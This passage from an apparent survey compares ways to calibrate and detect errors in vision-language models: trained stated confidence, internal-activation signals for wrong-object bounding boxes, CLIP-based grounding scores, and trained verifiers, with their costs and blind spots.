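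Stating two confidences did not help by itself. When Xiao and colleagues changed only the format, ECE was 0.164. Adding the visual certainty estimate lowered it to 0.121, and penalizing uncertain words in wrong responses more heavily lowered it to 0.098. The estimate only imperfectly predicts whether Gemini 3 Pro judged a description correct, with an AUROC of 0.75. A model that misreads an image clearly and without hesitation can get a high $S$, so training may teach it to be confident in such misreadings.

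### Good calibration without checking the answer

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether the trained models' confidence responds to errors in their written accounts. They made pairs of accounts that differed by one error in the visual description (such as a wrong colour or count), the reasoning or the answer. On average across the three kinds of error, the trained 4B model's confidence fell by only 5.3 percentage points, compared with 5.9 before training. The 8B model's confidence fell by 6.5 points after training, compared with 8.4 before. Errors in the visual description had the smallest effect.

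High confidence in the answer was appropriate despite the visual errors, because the image was still available and the answer in these pairs was still correct. Only the visual confidence should have fallen, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. Wrong answers are a clearer test. If none of the three average effects was negative, a wrong answer lowered the trained 8B model's confidence by at most about 20 points. Hiding the model's entire account from it slightly raised its average confidence.

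A model can be well calibrated without checking its answers if it learns how often it gets each kind of question right. Suppose half the questions are about colours and half are about counts, and the model answers 90% of the colour questions and 60% of the counting questions correctly. If it always states a confidence of 0.9 for colours and 0.6 for counts, it has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.70. But its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers to the counting questions, so an external check that can count could still help identify the wrong ones.

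Xiao and colleagues found that the trained 4B model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22 when they removed the image altogether. The confidence therefore depends on having an image, but it is not a reliable check of what the model wrote about the image.

### A second reading from the same pass

Some models answer a phrase such as "the man on the left" by writing the coordinates of a box. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, look for boxes around the wrong object. They fit a linear map that predicts the box from the model's internal activations just before it writes the coordinates. The map learns from the model's own boxes on about 2,000 unlabelled examples. If $\hat b$ is the written box and $r$ the predicted one, the error signal is

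$$u = 1 - \text{IoU}(r, \hat b).$$

The predicted box is too inaccurate to replace the written one, but a large disagreement between the two suggests the model chose the wrong object. Cui and colleagues add this signal, at half weight, to a second linear map. That map predicts how much the answer would change if the model saw a shifted image or answered again, so a user doesn't have to run those checks.

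The test ran six models on 1,200 new phrases. With a fifth of the answers sent for review, the signal raised the share of wrong-object boxes caught from 51% to 61%. The share of all errors caught hardly changed (51.8% to 52.4%), because the method caught fewer boxes that were on the right object but fitted badly. The signal is most useful when choosing the wrong object is a worse mistake than drawing a badly fitted box. It didn't help with small objects, such as those in many remote-sensing images.

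Much of the signal reflects how hard the phrase is for any model, since replacing a model's own disagreement with the average from the other five worked about as well. But the signal also contains some information about the individual answer. When one model was right and another chose the wrong object for the same phrase, the signal identified the wrong answer 61% of the time.

### External and internal signals on the same responses

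Two experiments directly compare external scores with the answering model's own confidence, and their results differ. *Seeing is Believing* (Deng, Chen and Hooi, 2024) scored sentences from three vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5, with CLIPScore and with the average log-probability that the model gave to its own words. CLIPScore was generally better at separating sentences with hallucinated objects from the rest, especially late in a description, where such errors were more common. The sentences were labeled only for hallucinated objects, the kind of error that CLIP detects best.

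They then used similarity scores to choose among candidate sentences during generation. The share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 44.7% to 29.7% with SigLIP and to 32.8% with the CLIP model that LLaVA uses as its image encoder. The check can therefore still help when it shares an encoder with the answering model, despite the risk of shared errors.

Cui and colleagues compared their internal signal with a small version of Grounding DINO that received the same phrases. Disagreement between the detector's top box and the written box detected wrong-object errors with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.86 for the internal signal. Adding the detector's disagreement to the second linear map raised AUROC by 0.001 (95% interval −0.021 to 0.022), while adding the internal signal raised it by 0.057.

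This was a hard test for the detector, because finding "the man on the left" takes more than recognising a man. Cui and colleagues also gave both signals the same fixed weight, which may have been too high for the weaker one, so a fitted weight might reveal a small benefit. A second vision-language model was a much better external check. Disagreement between its box and the answering model's written box had an AUROC of 0.81–0.91, and adding the internal signal raised this to 0.89–0.94.

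The two experiments are compatible if raw word probabilities are a weak internal signal of correctness and the activations contain a stronger one. A grounding score may then predict correctness better than word probabilities do, but add nothing to a prediction based on the activations. Neither experiment measured calibration or tested models that had learned to state their confidence.

Byun, Park and colleagues found in *Hallucination-Aware Calibration* that adding an image-based hallucination signal to a model's confidence raised AUROC by up to 7.3 points on open-ended medical questions. The typical gain may be much smaller.

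### Labels, access and cost

| Route | Training data | Access to the answering model | Extra cost per response | Errors it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf grounding score | None | Text only | One run of CLIP or a detector | Relations, negation and errors that both models make |
| Trained verifier (SpanCalib-VLM) | 13,594 responses with marked errors | Text only | About 1 second | Kinds of error missing from its training data |
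| Trained stated confidence (VL-Calibration) | 12,000 questions with answers | Ability to retrain it | A longer response | Misreadings made without hesitation |
| Internal signal (Cui and colleagues) | About 2,000 unlabelled examples | Internal activations | Up to 13% more time | Wrong choices already present before the box |

All four methods need some labelled responses from the task itself to give trustworthy probabilities. Abebe and Moslem's tagger takes 0.19 seconds per response, but the combined system also runs Qwen, which takes another 0.85 seconds.

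A separate model may make the same errors as the answering model. Cui and colleagues examined three models' errors in the half of the answers that their method rated least suspicious. Depending on the model, 74% to 86% of these errors were on phrases that at least one of four other models also got wrong. Faulty labels explain some of this overlap, but a second model would probably also miss many of the errors that internal signals miss.

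If a model is available only through a text interface, developers can't read its activations, so a grounding score or a trained verifier is the practical choice. Developers with access to the activations can use the internal signal to check every answer and a second model to check only the doubtful ones. When Cui and colleagues used a second model on 36% to 41% of the answers, AUROC for all errors rose by 0.02 to 0.03, and the whole process took about 1.4 times as much computation as answering alone.
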